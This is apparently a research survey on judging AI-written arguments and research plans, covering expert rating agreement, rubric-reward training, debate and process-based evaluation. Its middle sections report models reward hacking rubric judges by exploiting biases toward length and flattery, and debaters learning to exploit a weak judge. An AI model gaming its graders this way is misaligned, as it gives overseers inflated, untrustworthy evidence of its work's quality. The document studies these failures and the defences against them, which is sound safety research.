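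| Debate | Verdict of a judge who has heard two models argue opposite sides | Correct answers that the judge can't see |

Debate experiments usually have correct answers to compare the judge's verdicts with. In other forms of judging, verdicts are often compared with another judgement, so it matters how much experts agree.

### How far experts agree about arguments

Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism may agree that a particular objection to it is strong, even though nobody can establish whether it is the right moral theory. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with 951 critiques of texts on AI safety, decision theory, philosophy and politics. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its point is, how strongly it makes that point, whether its claims are correct, and how good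 it is overall.

One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports a belief. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique places the "ought" in the second premise, because calling all her moral beliefs true is a moral claim. The same experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

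Agreement was usually weaker than this. The two main raters differed by an average of 0.139 on the 209 critiques they both rated, using a measure that combines the separate qualities. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from the first rater by 0.208.

In a closer test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on average before the discussion, and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. Many of the large disagreements arose because people had read a text differently, and only three remained large after the discussion. In one case, raters agreed on how strong a critique was although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right.

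This is good evidence that careful experts can rate arguments consistently when they share a detailed rubric. But four of the six raters wrote the paper, and the group's average includes each person's own ratings, which makes each rater seem to agree more with the group. Consistent ratings can also be wrong, just as physicists were wrong when they shared a belief in the aether.

### Models as judges of arguments

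Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument an overall rating of 0.9. Newer models are better at rating critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the dataset to 1,461 critiques and combined it with two other tests. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, a model's score on the critiques is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. Because experts disagree among themselves, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

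The critiques make up 60% of the index. Another 20% tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% is multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The highest score to expect is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

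The consistency test is close to an evaluator for conceptual questions, because a program can apply it without knowing any of the answers. But a model could give perfectly consistent answers that are all wrong.

A few hundred expert ratings can greatly improve a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports how the open model Qwen 3.6-27B rated critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen gave at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. After training on expert ratings, it rated none of them that high. The training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen kept its gain when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not just memorised phrases.

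The difference between model-written and human-written critiques may be exaggerated, because the dataset's builders deliberately included some model-written critiques that judges overrated. But a judge in an automated search would have to reject fluent, worthless arguments of this kind. The researchers expect that a model trained to get high scores from even the improved judge would find ways to exploit it.

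*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews of whole papers focus on technical validity, with less attention to novelty than in expert reviews. A search guided by such reviews could produce a lot of sound but unoriginal work.

### Research ideas before and after anyone carries them out

Experts can also misjudge an idea they have examined carefully. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea that experts had already rated. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher received a random idea from topics they had chosen, spent an average of 103 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came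 from then wrote 181 reviews of the results.

| Average score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards. With so few projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' did, and that difference is statistically significant. In most cases, an idea's first score was only weakly related to its later one.

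People who reviewed the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Those who reviewed the finished projects could see whether it had, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that almost no proposal reviewer had mentioned. Some AI proposals had also impressed reviewers with plans to recruit native speakers or other experts as raters, but the researchers used automatic tests instead to save time and money. Si and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded the six ideas changed in this way.

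Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and all the ideas were about prompting language models, so the gap may differ for current models and other subjects. The study still shows that a group of experts can systematically overrate ideas from one source. Experiments exposed the error here, but an argument about how to align a system that does not exist yet may never be tested by experiment.

### Training a model on rubrics

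In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to plan research by having a frozen copy of it grade its plans. Other language models extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan for each goal should meet. The model in training saw only the goal, but the grader saw the criteria, which made its task easier than writing the plan. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

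Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal and had 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's. The trained model did worse on feasibility, where they preferred its plan only 36% of the time.

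This is one of the better results for training on judgement, because people who had no part in the training confirmed the gain. But nobody carried out the plans, and the experts may have overrated them the way Si and colleagues' reviewers overrated AI ideas.

Goel and colleagues also compared the experts with a panel of three leading models. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two judges each choose between two options equally often, a kappa of 0.297 means they agree about 65% of the time. A judge with this level of agreement can show which of two training methods is better over hundreds of plans, but its verdict on any single plan is weak evidence.

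### Why a judge is risky to optimise

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score with a simple formula:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Judges are biased toward long answers, flattery, and answers that vouch for their own correctness. A search can therefore raise a judge's score by improving the answer or by exploiting these biases, and the score doesn't show which happened. An exact check of a cap set has no bias or noise, so a higher score always means a larger cap set.

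Suppose the quality of 1,000 plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's errors are independent of quality and vary by the same amount. The plan with the highest score will typically score about 4.6 above the average, but only half of that, or 2.3, will be quality and the rest error. An exact check would find a plan about 3.2 above the average. Training is riskier than choosing from a fixed list because a model can learn to write answers that cause the judge to make these errors. Once real improvements become hard to find, most further gains in score may come from the judge's bias.

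Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this happening in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading its answers against rubrics. Three stronger models from different companies regraded the answers without influencing the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models judged unmet. This share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones.

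Testing the judge before training would have given little warning. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the panel on 83% of criteria. It made ordinary mistakes, giving full credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or when a passage was on the right topic but did not make the required claim.

### Defences, and how well they worked

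Using a stronger judge helped considerably. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected credit stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow during training. The stronger judge made fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in almost the same proportions. That is a bad sign for panels of models, which help most when their members make different mistakes.

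A better judge also can't correct a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three leading models to compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little was for avoiding errors. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can be bad. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

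Another defence is to stop training before the exploitation becomes severe. Goel and colleagues tracked Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of their model's plans while training it with the weaker judge. After about 120 steps, the weaker judge's scores kept rising but Claude's did not, so they used the version from step 100. The weaker judge also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less and less so. The human experts' low opinion of the plans' feasibility suggests that Claude was right. But a company training the most capable model has no stronger model to consult, and Goel and colleagues say it would need human experts instead.

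Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers while seeing the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores. The signal can show when to stop training, but not what the rubric left out.

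Other defences change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the criteria at every training step, so the model never has a fixed list to exploit. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, according to a stronger judge that rated answers to questions outside the training data. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training. Most of the evidence for these defences comes from stronger models' ratings, which would miss any error those models share with the judge.

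### Debate

In debate, an opponent points out flaws to a weak judge, in the hope that the judge will recognise them more easily than without help.

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recounts that short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a text they could not read in full. In a later experiment, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single debater argues for one answer. Results from hidden texts may be too optimistic a guide to alignment disputes, because in many of these the judge can read everything but lacks the skill to assess it, and a debater has no hidden passage to quote.

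Training on debates looks more promising. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate training with ordinary training on AI feedback, in which a judge rates answers without seeing an opponent's arguments. Accuracy rose and then collapsed under ordinary training as the model learned to exploit the judge, but it reached a higher peak under debate training and stayed there for many steps. One likely reason is that the model debates a copy of itself. If both copies learn that the judge rates long answers higher, neither gains an advantage.

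This matters for questions without known answers, where nobody could tell when to stop ordinary training before the collapse. But the experiment used questions with known answers, and accuracy levelled off below what training on the correct answers achieved. In another experiment, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* also cites, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

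The choice of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the finding in its title, which is a problem for automated search because human judges are slower than AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more positive about weak AI judges. It also cites a comparison of four games that represent oversight, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and overseen, but success became less likely in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

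### Evaluating the output or the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI system and how its developers trained it. A patient who can't assess a diagnosis relies on the second kind of evaluation when they trust it because the doctor has good training and a good record. Rubrics and debates evaluate the output. Evaluating the process means studying how a system behaves on tasks that people can check, or examining its internal workings, to predict how it will do on tasks that they can't. Most real evaluation combines the two.

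Carlsmith doubts that AI help can indefinitely extend people's ability to evaluate outputs. He finds it hard to imagine ordinary crowd workers reliably assessing new research in string theory, however much help they get. He is more hopeful about studying the process that produces the outputs. He thinks experiments on a system's behaviour can be very informative even when nobody understands its internals, as long as the system is not deliberately manipulating the evidence.

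Bowkis and colleagues consider a remedy of each kind for tasks that people judge with systematic errors. People could evaluate outputs better by dividing a hard question into easier ones and judging those separately. But some of the smaller questions will still be hard. One might be how much people can learn about the next system from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question.

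The separate answers also have to be combined. A debate can treat a claim as a chain of deductive steps, so one faulty step refutes the argument. But an estimate of a system's safety depends on many uncertain findings whose errors may be related, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no satisfactory method for combining these. They also suggest better interfaces, carefully chosen judges and structured deliberation, but doubt that these will be enough.

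The other remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can check, then rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict whatever they do measure. To find out directly whether the skill had carried over, someone would have to judge the agent's new tests, which is the task people find hard.

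Bowkis and colleagues also reject a popular argument for optimism, which is that models write well even though companies increasingly train them on mathematics and code. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so the models may have learned to write well from direct feedback on their writing.

Ratings of conceptual arguments offer a small test of whether reasoning skills carry over from mathematics and code to philosophy. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason at length before rating a critique made little difference. Their best guess was that companies had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it did not carry over to philosophy. But in the later study of a trained judge, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error from 0.065 to 0.050. That comparison was small and the two settings differed in other ways, but it suggests that the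 earlier result may not hold for newer models.

Researchers can test both remedies on problems whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can judge but a layperson can't, to see whether debate or some other method brings laypeople to the expert's verdict. They also suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the outcome but the model doesn't. Either experiment would give the supervision method itself a score, though only on questions that somebody had already answered. Agents could then try to improve the method automatically.
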